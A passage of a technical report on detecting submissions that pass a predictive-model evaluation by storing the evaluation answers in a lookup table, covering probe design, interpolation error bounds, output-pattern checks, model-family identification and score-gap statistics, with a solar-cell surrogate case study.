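Another approach, which takes more work, is to fit a model to the answers known so far, use it to choose the next probe, obtain the reference answer and fit again. *Active learning for efficiently training emulators of computationally expensive mathematical models* notes that such designs typically need fewer points than designs fixed in advance. Honestly trained models also tend to make their largest errors in steep and curved regions, so the evaluator should train one on the same data and run it on the same probes as a control.

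### Interpolation and extrapolation tests for surrogate models

Researchers who build surrogate models choose their own training data, so they can withhold some of it for testing. An evaluator with a finished submission has to generate new inputs instead, but can copy the layout of these tests.

Winkler and Stoll (2026), in *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions*, simulate the film of liquid between a silicon wafer and its polishing pad, and the swirling wake behind a cylinder. To test interpolation, they split the simulations at random, 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. To test extrapolation, they withhold the highest rotation rates or inflow speeds from training. For the film, their best model's error in total wall stress rose only from 2.7% to 3.2% beyond the training range, while a simple neural network's rose from 42% to 178%.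 Neither model is a lookup table, so a large error beyond the training range can't by itself show that a predictor is one.

The wake results also show that the choice of error measure matters. Beyond the training range, a model that almost completely flattened the oscillation had a lower average pointwise error than one that kept 75% of its power, because pointwise error heavily penalises a swirl on the wrong side. A fallback that returned an average of stored flows might benefit in the same way, so the evaluator should choose a measure that reflects what the user needs.

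*Physical-state supervision for design-only Gaussian process surrogates of implosion simulations* (2026) defines the outside region by distance from the centre of its designs. For each of a design's 20 variables, the study subtracts the median and divides by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values). The distance is the root mean square of the 20 results. The central 60% of designs are available for training, and the outer 20% (398 designs) are for testing. Leaving out the designs in between guarantees a gap between the two groups. The split doesn't use the simulation results of the test designs, so nobody can adjust it to favour a model.

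In mathematical benchmarks, the regions inside and outside the training range can be defined exactly. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, test methods that search for formulas. They use 128 training points with every variable between −2 and 2, then test on 8,192 new points from the same region and 8,192 with every variable between 2 and 4 in absolute value. On a simple quadratic, one existing method had a mean squared error of 0.11 inside the training region and 130 outside it. Another, which had the right terms in its library, was accurate to rounding error in both. Garmaev and colleagues treat a low error outside the training region as practical evidence that a method has found the underlying formula, which is reasonable when a compact formula exists.

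For predictions over time, Janssen and colleagues' benchmark can remove intermediate time steps from the training data to test interpolation, or remove the later steps to test extrapolation. It can also vary the width of the gap to measure how the error grows. *A surrogate model for topology optimisation of elastic structures via parametric autoencoders* (2025) presents a model that predicts efficient shapes for load-bearing parts, and tests it on twelve extrapolation splits of 2,700 cases. Relative errors in three of the splits were 41.8%, 44.0% and 60.0%, so testing on only one split could have been misleading.

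Roohi recommends separately reporting errors inside the range, beyond it and on new configurations. In his group's models, errors beyond the range were routinely several times larger than those inside it. If the evaluator pooled all these errors, genuine failures beyond the range could hide good performance inside it.

### Inputs that have no midpoint

Midpoints and gap centres can be used as probe points only if the average of two inputs is another valid input. The inputs to addition modulo 97 are whole numbers, so the average of 3 and 4 isn't valid. Chess positions and C programs can't be averaged. If a dataset uses 1 for a cat, 2 for a dog and 3 for a rabbit, averaging the codes for cat and rabbit gives the code for dog, even though a dog isn't midway between the two.

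A formula may have no real value even at an ordinary input. One of the test formulas in Garmaev and colleagues is −2.05 log(1.56x² − 0.55x − 2.15). It has a real value at x = −2 and x = 2, but not at the midpoint, x = 0, where it requires the logarithm of −2.15. Garmaev and colleagues discard such points. Sometimes the evaluator can repair an invalid probe instead. After drawing a random gas mixture, Janssen and colleagues recalculate the number of electrons so that the gas has no overall electric charge.

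For inputs that consist of separate fields, the evaluator can use combinations that don't occur in the evaluation set. If the set includes a black terrier and a white spaniel, a white terrier would be a new combination of familiar values. Ten breeds, six colours and four sizes make 240 combinations, so an evaluation set that covers 60 of them leaves 180 to test, minus any that don't exist in real animals. A nearest-neighbour rule can still match a new combination on two of the three fields, so the best combinations are those where changing one field changes the answer.

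If a question contains numbers, the evaluator can instead change them and recalculate the answer with a formula. For example, if a question asks for the cost of 12 pens at £3 each, changing 12 to 17 changes the answer from £36 to £51. An exact-match table has no entry for the new question, and a fallback that looks for the most similar text would return £36. The evaluator also has to check that the new question still makes sense, because a question about six children sharing 24 sweets equally no longer works if 24 becomes 25.

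The most flexible source of probes is a generator, a program that creates valid inputs at random. For chess, it could play random legal moves from the starting position, which guarantees a legal position. For a compiler, it could write random C programs. The evaluator should use a long secret seed (the number that determines the generator's random choices). A 16-bit seed allows at most 65,536 different inputs, and a submitter with a copy of the generator could store them all. Generated inputs can also be unlike real ones. Random moves often lead to positions that no human game would reach, so a model legitimately trained on human games may fail on them.

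Similarity is harder to judge for these inputs than for numbers. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the correct answer, while rewording the whole sentence may not change it. The evaluator can therefore choose probes that look almost the same as an evaluation input but have a different correct answer. This is like probing a numerical function where it is steep.

### Getting the reference answers

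If the evaluation answers came from a simulator, the evaluator can run it again at the probes, though this can be slow. In Winkler and Stoll, one simulation takes about 11 hours for the polishing film and 0.77 hours for the wake, so 50 probes run one after another would take about 550 hours for the film and 39 hours for the wake. The evaluator should use the same simulator version and settings as in the original runs, and first rerun a few evaluation inputs to confirm that it reproduces the official answers. Otherwise, a change in the simulator could look like a drop in the predictor's accuracy.

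Simulators have errors of their own. The chemistry solver in Janssen and colleagues works to a relative tolerance of one in a million, but simulations that use random numbers can be much noisier. For these, Roohi recommends comparing how much the model differs from the simulator with how much two runs of the simulator differ from each other. If two runs typically differ by 0.03, a tolerance of 0.01 will reject many correct predictions. Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but halving it takes four times as many runs. Roohi also stresses that agreement with a simulator doesn't establish agreement with experiment, so a pass supports a claim about the physical world only if someone has checked the simulator against measurements.

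For some tasks, an existing trusted program can supply the right answers. A calculator can compute sines, and compiling a C program with gcc and running it can give the expected output. These answers take almost no effort to get, but the trusted program may have bugs, and some questions have more than one correct answer. For example, the C standard leaves the behaviour of certain programs undefined, so two correct compilers can produce different results. The evaluator can run two independent implementations and discard the probes where they disagree, though this may remove some of the hardest cases.

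Other tasks need new labels, so somebody has to look at each new photograph or wait until each newly listed pet finds a home. Labelling each probe takes time or money, and labellers make mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect predictor will appear to miss about 5% of the probes. Several people can label each input to reduce these errors, and they should follow the same instructions as the original labellers.

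When getting the correct answer is impractical, the evaluator can check whether the submission's outputs are consistent with each other, using relations that correct outputs must satisfy. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. For example, adding an unused variable to a C program shouldn't change what the compiled program prints, and a mirrored photograph of a terrier still shows a terrier. A predicted fluid flow shouldn't create or destroy mass.

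The relation must be one that a table would violate. The sine function satisfies f(x + 0.5) = −f(x), but the 11-row table with a nearest-neighbour fallback can satisfy it with wrong answers. It returns 0.588 at x = 0.13 and −0.588 at x = 0.63, both wrong, because the stored answers have the same symmetry. A program that always returns 0 also satisfies the relation. A better relation is f(x)² + f(x + 0.25)² = 1. At x = 0.13 the table returns 0.588 for both f(x) and f(x + 0.25), so the sum of squares is 0.69. Errors within the tolerance of 0.05 could move the sum by at most about 0.15, so at least one output must be outside the tolerance.

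To check a metamorphic relation, the evaluator only has to run the submission twice. If the relation fails by more than the tolerance allows, at least one output is wrong, though the evaluator may not know which. Both outputs could still be wrong when the relation holds, so these checks are better at catching bad submissions than at confirming good ones.

### From frozen submission to retired probes

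The evaluator should carry out these steps in order:

1. Freeze the submission. The evaluator keeps a copy and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file.
2. Draw the probes with a secret random seed and remove any that duplicate evaluation inputs. How many to draw depends on the size of the difference that the evaluator wants to detect.
3. Obtain the reference answers and set the tolerance before looking at the submission's outputs, so that there is no temptation to discard inconvenient probes.
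4. Shuffle the probes with the evaluation inputs and put them all in the same format, with the same field names, image size and number of decimal places.
5. Run the submission without network access, on a machine that contains neither the reference answers nor the program that produced them. Restart it for each input so that it can't keep a record of earlier ones.
6. Score the outputs, and retire any probes that the submitter gets to see.

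Mixing the inputs prevents a submission from detecting that the whole session is an audit and behaving differently throughout, for example by switching to a slow but accurate method that it never uses in the official evaluation. It doesn't hide the probes from a submission that uses a lookup table, which can still check whether each input is in the table. Mixing also makes the comparison fairer to legitimate models. A language model may handle 0.35 and 0.3500000000 differently, so a difference in format could lower its score on the probes.

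A submitter who has seen a probe can add it to the table. Scores can also reveal hidden answers, as Whitehill showed by reconstructing test labels from his Kaggle scores. The evaluator can reduce this leakage by reporting only a pass or a fail. Ten of these results carry at most ten bits of information, far too little to work out the answers to fifty numerical probes. But a submitter with unlimited attempts may eventually pass by luck, so the evaluator should limit attempts too.

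If reference answers are quick to compute, the safest policy is to draw new probes for every submission. At 11 hours per simulation, this may take too long, and the evaluator might instead keep a hidden set and replace part of it after each round. The evaluator can still publish retired probes with their reference answers and the submission's outputs, so that other people can check the verdict.

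## How nearest-neighbour and smoothing fallbacks let a table pass

A probe exposes a table only if the table's fallback rule gives a wrong answer for that input. Numerical analysis gives precise conditions for when this happens, because engineers have long had honest reasons to fill the gaps in tables. *Interpolation* (Patera and Yano, 2014) lists the speed of sound in air at nine temperatures, every 10 kelvin from 230 to 310. At 248 kelvin, the physical formula gives 315.7 metres per second. The nearest row gives 316.9, and a straight line between the rows for 240 and 250 gives 315.6. If someone submitted these nine rows with the straight-line rule as a learned predictor, its answers would be within 0.1 metres per second of the formula at every temperature in the range.

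### Error bounds for one input variable

Suppose the rows of a table are a distance h apart and every stored answer is correct. The function's slope is f′, and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes, which measures how sharply the function bends.

A nearest-neighbour fallback never has to reach farther than h/2. The difference between f(x) and the stored answer f(xᵢ) is the integral of f′ from xᵢ to x, which can't exceed the distance times the steepest slope. So

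error ≤ (h/2) × max|f′|.

The simplest useful smoothing fallback is linear interpolation, which joins neighbouring rows with a straight line. At 0.32, it returns 80% of the answer for 0.3 plus 20% of the answer for 0.4. Its bound is

error ≤ (h²/8) × max|f″|.

Engineering LibreTexts' *Interpolation of Univariate Functions* proves this for one cell, the stretch between neighbouring rows a and b:

1. Let L be the straight line between the two stored answers, and choose any point c inside the cell.
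2. Add λ(x − a)(x − b) to the line, with the number λ chosen so that the new curve passes through f(c). The added term is zero at a and b, so the curve still matches f there too.
3. The difference between f and the curve is now zero at a, c and b. Between two zeros of a smooth function there is always a point where its slope is zero (Rolle's theorem). The slope of the difference is therefore zero at two points or more, and its second derivative is zero at some point ξ.
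4. The line has no second derivative and the added term has 2λ, so f″(ξ) = 2λ.
5. Therefore f(c) − L(c) = ½f″(ξ)(c − a)(c − b). The product (c − a)(c − b) is largest in size at the midpoint, where it is h²/4, and this gives the bound.

Halving the spacing halves the nearest-neighbour bound but divides the linear one by four.

Both bounds hold only for smooth functions. Engineering LibreTexts gives the example of a function that equals sin(πx) up to x = 1/3 and half of that afterwards, so it drops by 0.43 at that point. However close together the rows are, any interpolation rule can be badly wrong near the drop. Random probes may still miss this error. With rows every 0.01, a nearest-neighbour table switches from the row before the drop to the row after it at x = 0.335 instead of 0.3333, and only about one random probe in 600 lands between those two points.

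A cleverer rule can't recover information that the rows don't contain. *A Theoretical Introduction to Numerical Analysis* calls the resulting error unavoidable, because it depends on the smoothness of the function and the spacing of the data rather than the technique. Suppose the rows are a distance h apart, every stored answer is 0, and the submitter knows only that the slope never exceeds K in magnitude. Halfway between two rows, the correct answer could be anything from −Kh/2 to Kh/2, so any output could be off by at least Kh/2. The same limit applies to a genuine model built from only those answers and that bound on the slope.

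### The sine table at a tolerance of 0.01

For sin(2πx), the steepest slope is 2π, or 6.28, and the largest second derivative is 4π², or 39.5. The following table gives the error bounds for a lookup table that covers 0 to 1. It also includes bounds for two more smoothing rules, which fit a parabola through three neighbouring rows or a cubic through four.

| Fallback rule | Bound with 11 rows | Bound with 101 rows | Rows that guarantee an error of at most 0.01 |
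|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.31 | 0.031 | 316 |
| Linear interpolation | 0.049 | 0.0005 | 24 |
| Parabola through three rows | 0.016 | 0.00002 | 13 |
| Cubic through four rows | 0.0065 | 0.0000006 | 10 |

At a tolerance of 0.01, an 11-row table with a nearest-neighbour fallback fails about 94% of random probes between 0 and 1, and one with linear interpolation fails about 75%. With 101 rows, linear interpolation passes everywhere, but the nearest-neighbour table still fails about 43% of random probes and 80 of the 100 midpoints between adjacent rows.

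At the tolerance of 0.05 used in the earlier examples, the 11-row table with linear interpolation passes every probe in the interval. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 makes the table fail, but the fitted polynomial then also fails within about 0.008 of either end, including at the evaluation inputs 0 and 1. The cubic rule still passes everywhere at 0.01 with the original 11 rows, so for a function this smooth, a good fallback rule can pass using only the evaluation answers.

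The evaluator can often predict whether a linear fallback will pass without knowing a formula for the function. The worst error of linear interpolation is roughly one eighth of the largest second difference among the evaluation answers. In the 11-row table, the largest second difference is 0.363 in size, which gives an estimate of about 0.045, and the actual worst error is 0.049. If the estimate is well below the tolerance, probes between the rows probably won't catch a linear fallback. The estimate fails when the function oscillates between the rows. For example, with rows every 0.01, the second differences of sin(100πx) are all zero.

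### More input variables

A table with 11 points for each of d input variables has 11ᵈ rows. That is 121 rows for two variables, 1.8 million for six and about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for ten. At eight bytes per answer, the ten-variable table takes up about 207 gigabytes, and the submitter must also obtain 26 billion answers to fill it.

The extra rows only keep the spacing the same. The centre of a cell is h√d/2 from the nearest row, so the nearest-neighbour bound becomes (h√d/2) times the steepest slope in any direction. Linear interpolation in every variable blends the 2ᵈ corners of the cell, and its bound is h²/8 times the sum of the largest second derivatives along each variable. To halve the nearest-neighbour bound in ten dimensions, the submitter has to halve the spacing, which takes about 1,024 times as many rows. Halving the linear interpolation bound takes about 32 times as many, because that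 bound falls with the square of the spacing. Patera and Yano call this slow improvement in high dimensions the curse of dimensionality.

Most submitters have only the evaluation answers. In ten dimensions, an evaluation set of 10,000 inputs has only as many points as a grid with about 2.5 values per variable. A fallback rule will therefore be far off at many probes unless the function is nearly flat or nearly linear.

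Counting the variables on the input form can overstate how large a table needs to be, though. If the answer depends on only two of the ten variables, a table with 121 rows does as well as one with 26 billion. If the answer is a sum of ten parts that each depend on one variable, ten tables with 11 rows each are enough. An evaluator should check how many variables affect the answer, and whether they interact, before relying on the count.

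### Classification and the class boundary

When the answers are categories, a nearest-neighbour rule errs mainly near where the category changes. Suppose the correct label is "no" up to x = 0.53 and "yes" beyond it. The 11-row table switches at 0.55, halfway between its rows for 0.5 and 0.6, so it is wrong only between 0.53 and 0.55. It would answer all of fifty random probes correctly more than a third of the time.

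Targeted probes work much better. The evaluation labels at 0.5 and 0.6 differ, so the boundary lies between them. The evaluator gets the reference labels at 0.55 ("yes"), then 0.525 ("no"), then 0.5375 ("yes"). The table returns "no" at 0.5375, so the third probe exposes it.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, make this precise for a rule that takes a vote among the k nearest of n rows. Around each input, they draw a ball containing roughly k/n of all inputs. If the labels in the ball don't clearly favour the right class, the input belongs to what they call the effective boundary. They prove that, with high probability, the share of inputs on which the rule disagrees with the best possible classifier is at most the share in the effective boundary, plus a small extra term. Testing three inputs near the boundary may therefore reveal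 more than testing a thousand deep inside the two classes.

Some inputs have no certain label. For example, two pets with identical advertisements may find homes at different speeds. The best possible classifier always picks the more likely label, and its error rate, R*, is called the Bayes error. If the rows come from the same source as the new inputs, then under mild conditions the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule approaches a value no higher than 2R*(1 − R*) as the number of rows grows without limit (Cover and Hart, 1967, *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*).

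With enough rows, the nearest one is practically the same input as the probe, but its label is a separate random draw. If "yes" has a probability of 0.9, the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time. Two independent draws differ with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, so the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong 18% of the time. If each input fully determines its label, the best classifier's error rate, R*, is 0, and the nearest-neighbour rule's error rate approaches 0 as rows are added.

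A large enough table will pass nearly all random probes, which is a problem for an evaluator who relies on them. But the theorem applies when the supply of rows is unlimited, and a submitter with only the evaluation answers has a fixed number.

### Targets that defeat a nearest-neighbour rule

Patera and Yano note that interpolation works only because a smooth function has related values at neighbouring inputs. In some tasks, the answer for the nearest input is unhelpful or reliably wrong.

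Parity is the standard example. The input is a string of ones and zeros, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even, so changing any single digit reverses the answer. There are about a million strings of 20 digits. If a table stores a random half of them, almost every missing string has a stored neighbour that differs in one digit and therefore has the opposite answer. The nearest-neighbour rule gets nearly every missing string wrong, which is much worse than guessing. A vote among the one-digit neighbours is no better, because they all have the same wrong answer.

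For addition modulo 97, the answer stored for (a + 1, b) is always wrong for (a, b). But a smoothing rule that averages the answers for (a − 1, b) and (a + 1, b) is right for 95 of the 97 possible remainders. If the correct remainder is 40, for example, the neighbours have 39 and 41, which average to 40. The rule fails only at 0 and 96, where one neighbour has wrapped around. Probes with those remainders expose it, but a random probe usually doesn't.

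The averaging rule also fails on powers. Suppose the task is to find the remainder when 5ᵃ is divided by 97, and let u be the answer for a − 1. Up to multiples of 97, the answers for a and a + 1 are then 5u and 25u. If the average of the two neighbours were right, u + 25u would equal 2 × 5u up to a multiple of 97, so 16u would be a multiple of 97. That is impossible because 97 is prime and divides neither 16 nor u. On a task like this, a table needs either a row for every input or a program that computes the rule.

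### Traces in the outputs

A fallback rule also leaves a pattern in the outputs, even when every output is within the tolerance. The evaluator can look for this pattern by running the submission at closely spaced inputs, and doesn't need reference answers to do so.

A nearest-neighbour fallback produces flat steps with jumps halfway between stored inputs. In the 11-row table, the output stays at 0.9511 from 0.3 to 0.35, then drops to 0.5878. The evaluator can locate the jump to within a ten-millionth in twenty runs by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The evaluator can also use the jumps to find extra rows. If they occur at 0.325 and 0.375, there must be a row at 0.35, because each jump lies midway between two rows. Starting from one known row, the evaluator can work out the others in turn.

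Linear interpolation produces straight segments with a kink at each stored evaluation input. Its error is zero at those inputs and largest near the middle of the interval between them. Between 0.2 and 0.3, for example, the error rises from 0 to 0.037 at 0.225 and 0.049 at 0.25, then falls back to 0. There is no reason to expect a model developed without the evaluation answers to be most accurate at exactly the evaluation inputs, but a model trained on those answers may show the same pattern.

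Some smoothing rules produce the reverse pattern, with larger errors near a stored input than midway between two. Suppose a table returns the exact answer for a stored input and otherwise the plain average of the two nearest answers. At 0.35 the average is 0.769, which misses by only 0.04. At 0.301 it is also 0.769, but the correct answer is 0.949. The output jumps by 0.18 as soon as the input moves away from 0.3. A slightly changed evaluation input is a weak probe against a nearest-neighbour rule, but it easily catches this rule, while a midpoint may not.

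### The second-difference check

To test for linear interpolation, the evaluator can run the submission a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way across a cell, and calculate

output at ¼ − 2 × output at ½ + output at ¾.

Three points on a straight line give 0, apart from rounding error. Near the peak of the sine curve, in the cell from 0.2 to 0.3, the correct values are 0.98769, 1 and 0.98769, so the result is −0.0246. The fitted polynomial gives −0.0253. Even in the straightest cells, such as the one from 0 to 0.1, the sine function gives −0.0076.

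The same calculation centred on a stored input shows where the bending occurs. In the following table, the middle point moves from 0.3 towards 0.4, and the outer points stay 0.025 away on either side of it.

| Middle point | Sine function | Linear interpolation | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.300 (stored input) | −0.023 | −0.091 | 0 |
| 0.325 | −0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.350 (midpoint) | −0.020 | 0 | −0.363 |
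| 0.375 | −0.017 | 0 | 0.363 |

The sine function bends by a similar amount at each position. The linear table bends only at the stored input. The nearest-neighbour table gives large values of opposite sign on either side of its jump. Here, it uses the lower row when two are equally close.

Linear interpolation over 101 rows passes every accuracy probe at a tolerance of 0.01, but this check can still detect it. The check gives about −0.00025 for the sine function near its peak and 0 for the table. The submission has to report enough digits to show this difference, because rounding to three decimal places can shift the result by up to 0.002.

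A submitter can also add a small random-looking error to each output. The evaluator can detect this by moving the three points closer together, because the error stops the second difference from shrinking towards zero as it would for a smooth function. A smooth error would be harder to find. Interpolation with parabolas or cubics doesn't give a zero second difference even without added error. To detect a cubic, the evaluator needs the fourth difference of five evenly spaced points inside a cell. For the 11-row sine table, this means distinguishing the cubic's 0 from the sine's value of about 0.0001.

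### Networks and trees with kinks and steps

Common kinds of learned model also produce straight segments and flat steps, so these shapes don't prove that a predictor is a table. Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If a network has one input and only these units, its output is made of straight segments, and the second difference is exactly 0 in most cells. A decision tree repeatedly compares an input with a threshold and returns a constant for each resulting region, so its outputs form steps.

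The deciding evidence is the position of the kinks and steps. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the unit max(0, wx + b) has its kink at x = −b/w, and training sets w and b without reference to the evaluation grid. If nine kinks fell at random between 0 and 1, the chance that each of the nine evaluation inputs from 0.1 to 0.9 had one within 0.001 would be about 2 in 10¹⁹. Finding a kink that close to every evaluation input would therefore be very strong evidence that the evaluation inputs are built into the program.

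Common decision-tree software places each threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values, so a full-depth tree honestly trained on the points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on will have the same steps as the nearest-neighbour table. To tell the two apart, the evaluator should ask for the training inputs and check whether the jumps fall midway between them, as is normal for a tree, or midway between evaluation inputs that the developer never had.

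### Probes for each fallback rule

| Fallback rule | Probes that expose it | When accuracy probes can't | Trace that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact match only) | Any input without a row | The table has a row for every possible input | None |
| Nearest neighbour, numerical answers | Inputs near the middle of a cell where the function is steep | (h/2) × steepest slope is within the tolerance | Jumps halfway between rows |
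| Nearest neighbour, categories | Inputs between neighbours with different labels | The table switches category at the true boundary | Straight stretches of boundary midway between rows |
| Average of the two nearest rows | Inputs just beside a row where the function is steep | (h/2) × steepest slope is within the tolerance | Jumps at the rows |
| Linear interpolation | Inputs near the middle of a cell where the function bends | (h²/8) × largest second derivative is within the tolerance | Kinks at the rows |
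| Parabola or cubic | Places where the function jumps or oscillates between rows | The function is very smooth for the spacing | Faint changes in curvature at or between the rows |

No probe can detect a table whose outputs are correct everywhere. Such a table may need only a few rows. If the function is made of straight segments, such as a tax schedule with fixed rates between thresholds, a table with a row at each threshold and linear interpolation reproduces it exactly, including the kinks.

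### Identifying a model's family from its answers

Researchers have tried to identify the learning technique behind a program from its answers alone. Fabra-Boluda, Ferri and colleagues (2020), in *Family and Prejudice*, start from the observation that different techniques behave similarly where training examples are dense and diverge where they are sparse. They compared 65 techniques on 75 datasets, using inputs in which each variable was generated independently so that combinations unusual in real data would appear.

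In *Cracking black-box models*, Fabra-Boluda, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues build an identification method on the same idea:

1. They generate random inputs, 100 for each input variable, spread evenly over each variable's range.
2. They run the unknown model on these inputs and record its answers.
3. They train 11 imitators on the results, one from each of 11 families, including decision trees, neural networks and nearest-neighbour models.
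4. They generate a second set of inputs and measure how closely each imitator's answers match those of the unknown model.

If the unknown model gives only labels, they measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that would occur by chance. If it gives a probability for each class, they use the average difference between the probabilities.

They tried this on 275 models, one from each family on each of 25 datasets. Choosing the family of the closest imitator was right about 31% of the time, against about 9% for guessing. They then trained a second-level model to predict the family from all 11 agreement scores, each time testing it on a dataset it hadn't seen. That model was right 40.7% of the time with labels, 45.5% with probabilities and 50.5% with both.

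The best version recognised 15 of the 25 nearest-neighbour models (60%). It also mislabelled 15 of the other 250 models (6%) as nearest-neighbour. Seven of those 15 were support vector machines, which separate classes with a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The label was therefore ten times as likely for a nearest-neighbour model as for any other. If one submission in a hundred were a nearest-neighbour table, and the same rates applied, about nine in ten of the submissions given this label would not be nearest-neighbour tables. The rates might well differ, since the nearest-neighbour models in the study classified each input by a vote among five neighbours and all the tasks were classification.

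In a smaller test on ten datasets, 1,000 inputs per variable gave no better results on average than 100, perhaps because all the imitators became accurate enough to look alike. Queries on a regular grid did worse than random ones. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, also find that success depends heavily on the choice of queries. In their framework, the upper limit on the probability of doing no better than chance falls exponentially with the number of queries, at a rate that depends on the queries' quality. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017) searches for the inputs whose answers reveal most about the unknown network.

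An evaluator who suspects a stored table has an easier task. *FBI* (2022), a method for recognising image classifiers from their answers to ordinary images, distinguishes identification, where the investigator has no prior idea what the model is, from detection, where they test one particular hypothesis. Both require the investigator to have their own copy of the candidate models. The evaluator already has the evaluation inputs and answers, so they can build the suspected table, add each plausible fallback rule, and compare the outputs with the submission's.

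For example, at input 0.3417, the 11-row table returns 0.9511 with a nearest-neighbour fallback and 0.7996 with linear interpolation, while the reference answer is 0.8386. A submission that returns 0.7996 and matches the linearly interpolated table to four decimal places on 49 other random probes almost certainly computes the same function as that table, though this doesn't settle whether such an interpolant could count as a learned model. A mismatch is less informative, since the submitter may have stored extra rows, measured distance differently or blended the answers in a way the evaluator didn't try.

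## Measuring the score gap, and honest models that also fail between grid points

The score gap is the submission's accuracy on the evaluation inputs minus its accuracy on the probes. The evaluator can compute it without guessing the fallback rule, which matching the submission's outputs against a suspected table would require. An exact-match table with perfect stored answers has a gap close to 100 points, unless its default answer is often right. A predictor that does equally well on both sets has a gap of 0.

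### A gap of 39 points

Suppose a submission gets 198 of 200 evaluation inputs right and 120 of 200 probes. Its accuracies are 99% and 60%, so the gap is 39 points. A different 200 probes would give a slightly different figure. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of inputs, the standard error of the gap is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Here the standard error is √(0.00005 + 0.0012), or about 3.5 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 32 to 46 points. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the probes, because an accuracy near 100% varies little from sample to sample. The evaluator can therefore narrow the interval most by adding probes. At the same accuracies, 50 probes would give a margin of about 14 points and 800 would give about 4.

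The formula breaks down if a program gets everything in one set right, because that set then contributes no uncertainty. Wilson's method for proportions avoids this, and for 198 and 120 it gives the same interval to the nearest point.

The gap can be small even when the program contains a large table of stored answers, if it also contains a good model. Suppose the model is right with probability q on any input, and the program has stored answers for a share s of the evaluation inputs. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)q on the evaluation inputs and q on the probes, so the gap is s(1 − q). If the model is right 60% of the time, a gap of 39 points means the program stores almost all the answers. If the model is right 95% of the time and the program stores a tenth of the answers, the gap is only half a point. Even with 14,000 inputs in each set, the interval for the gap would exclude zero only about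 half the time.

### How many probes to draw

If a table with a fallback rule is correct on a fraction c of fresh inputs, it passes all n independent probes with probability cⁿ. For c = 0.9, this probability falls below 1% at 44 probes.

| Share of fresh inputs the table gets right | Probes that leave under a 1% chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 44 |
| 99% | 459 |
| 99.9% | 4,603 |

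An evaluator can reasonably demand a perfect score on a task like modular addition, where a program that implements the rule never errs, but that standard is too strict for most learned predictors. A model that is right 99% of the time would miss at least one of 44 probes in about 36% of tests, so the evaluator should compare error rates instead.

By the same arithmetic, a submission that gets all of 300 probes right could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, since a program with that rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n probes, this bound is approximately 3/n, which gives 6% for 50 probes and 0.1% for 3,000.

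### When the probes are not independent draws

These figures assume that the evaluator draws each probe independently from the inputs that the author's claim covers. This is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose the evaluator takes 20 arithmetic questions and changes the numbers in each one ten times. If a program that gets one version right gets all ten right, the 200 probes carry only as much information as 20. The interval for the 39-point gap then widens to about 17 to 61. More generally, n probes in groups of m are worth

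n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ρ = 0.3, the 200 probes are worth about 54.

The evaluator should report probes aimed at weak spots, such as the centres of large gaps, separately from random draws, because targeted probes violate the assumption in another way.

Testing more submissions produces more false alarms. If 100 honest developers submit models with a true gap of zero, about five of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance, and about half of those will show a gap in the direction a table would produce. An evaluator who screens many submissions should repeat the test with new probes before accusing anyone.

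Even a gap far too large to be due to chance shows only that the program does better on the evaluation inputs than on the probes. The program may have stored the evaluation answers, but a recent study of solar cells found a very large gap in a model that had stored none.

### A grid-trained model of solar cells

In *Interpretable machine learning diagnosis of degradation mechanisms in lead-free RbSn0.5Ge0.5I3 solar cells*, Sarker and Imtiaz (2026) trained surrogate models to predict the efficiency of simulated cells. They varied six inputs: the thickness of the light-absorbing layer, the density of defects inside it, the defect densities at its two interfaces, and the doping of the layers on either side. Four values of each gave a grid of 4⁶ = 4,096 devices. They trained on 3,072 of these and tested on the remaining 1,024. They then tested the same models on 300 new devices, drawn from a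 space-filling design within the ranges the grid spans.

They measured accuracy with R², which compares a model's squared errors with those of a rule that always returns the average correct answer. A perfect model has an R² of 1, a model that does as well as the rule has an R² of 0, and a worse model has a negative R².

| Model | R² on held-out grid devices | R² on off-grid devices | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
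| XGBoost | 0.9997 | 0.579 | 0.42 |
| Random forest | 0.9987 | 0.811 | 0.19 |
| Neural network | 0.9979 | 0.994 | 0.004 |
| Quadratic regression | 0.9689 | 0.955 | 0.01 |
| Linear regression | 0.8024 | 0.725 | 0.08 |

XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. It had the best score on the grid and the worst between grid points. When it predicted the cells' electric current instead of their efficiency, its R² between grid points was −0.34, which is worse than predicting the average current for every device.

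Sarker and Imtiaz attribute the drop to the flat steps in a tree's output. The grid has defect densities of 10¹⁴, 10¹⁵, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ per cubic centimetre. A tree can place a threshold between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶, but it has no training data there to show how the efficiency changes. With only four levels for each input, the model behaves much like a table of 4,096 cells with one answer in each, and between grid points it makes the same kind of error as a nearest-neighbour fallback. The neural network and the quadratic formula vary smoothly, so their scores drop little.

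Part of the linear model's drop in R² may come from how R² is calculated rather than from larger errors. Half the values on a four-level grid lie at the ends of the range, so their variance is five thirds that of values drawn uniformly from the range. If the correct answers also vary more on the grid, errors of the same size give a higher R² there. An evaluator who uses R² should therefore also compare the errors in their original units.

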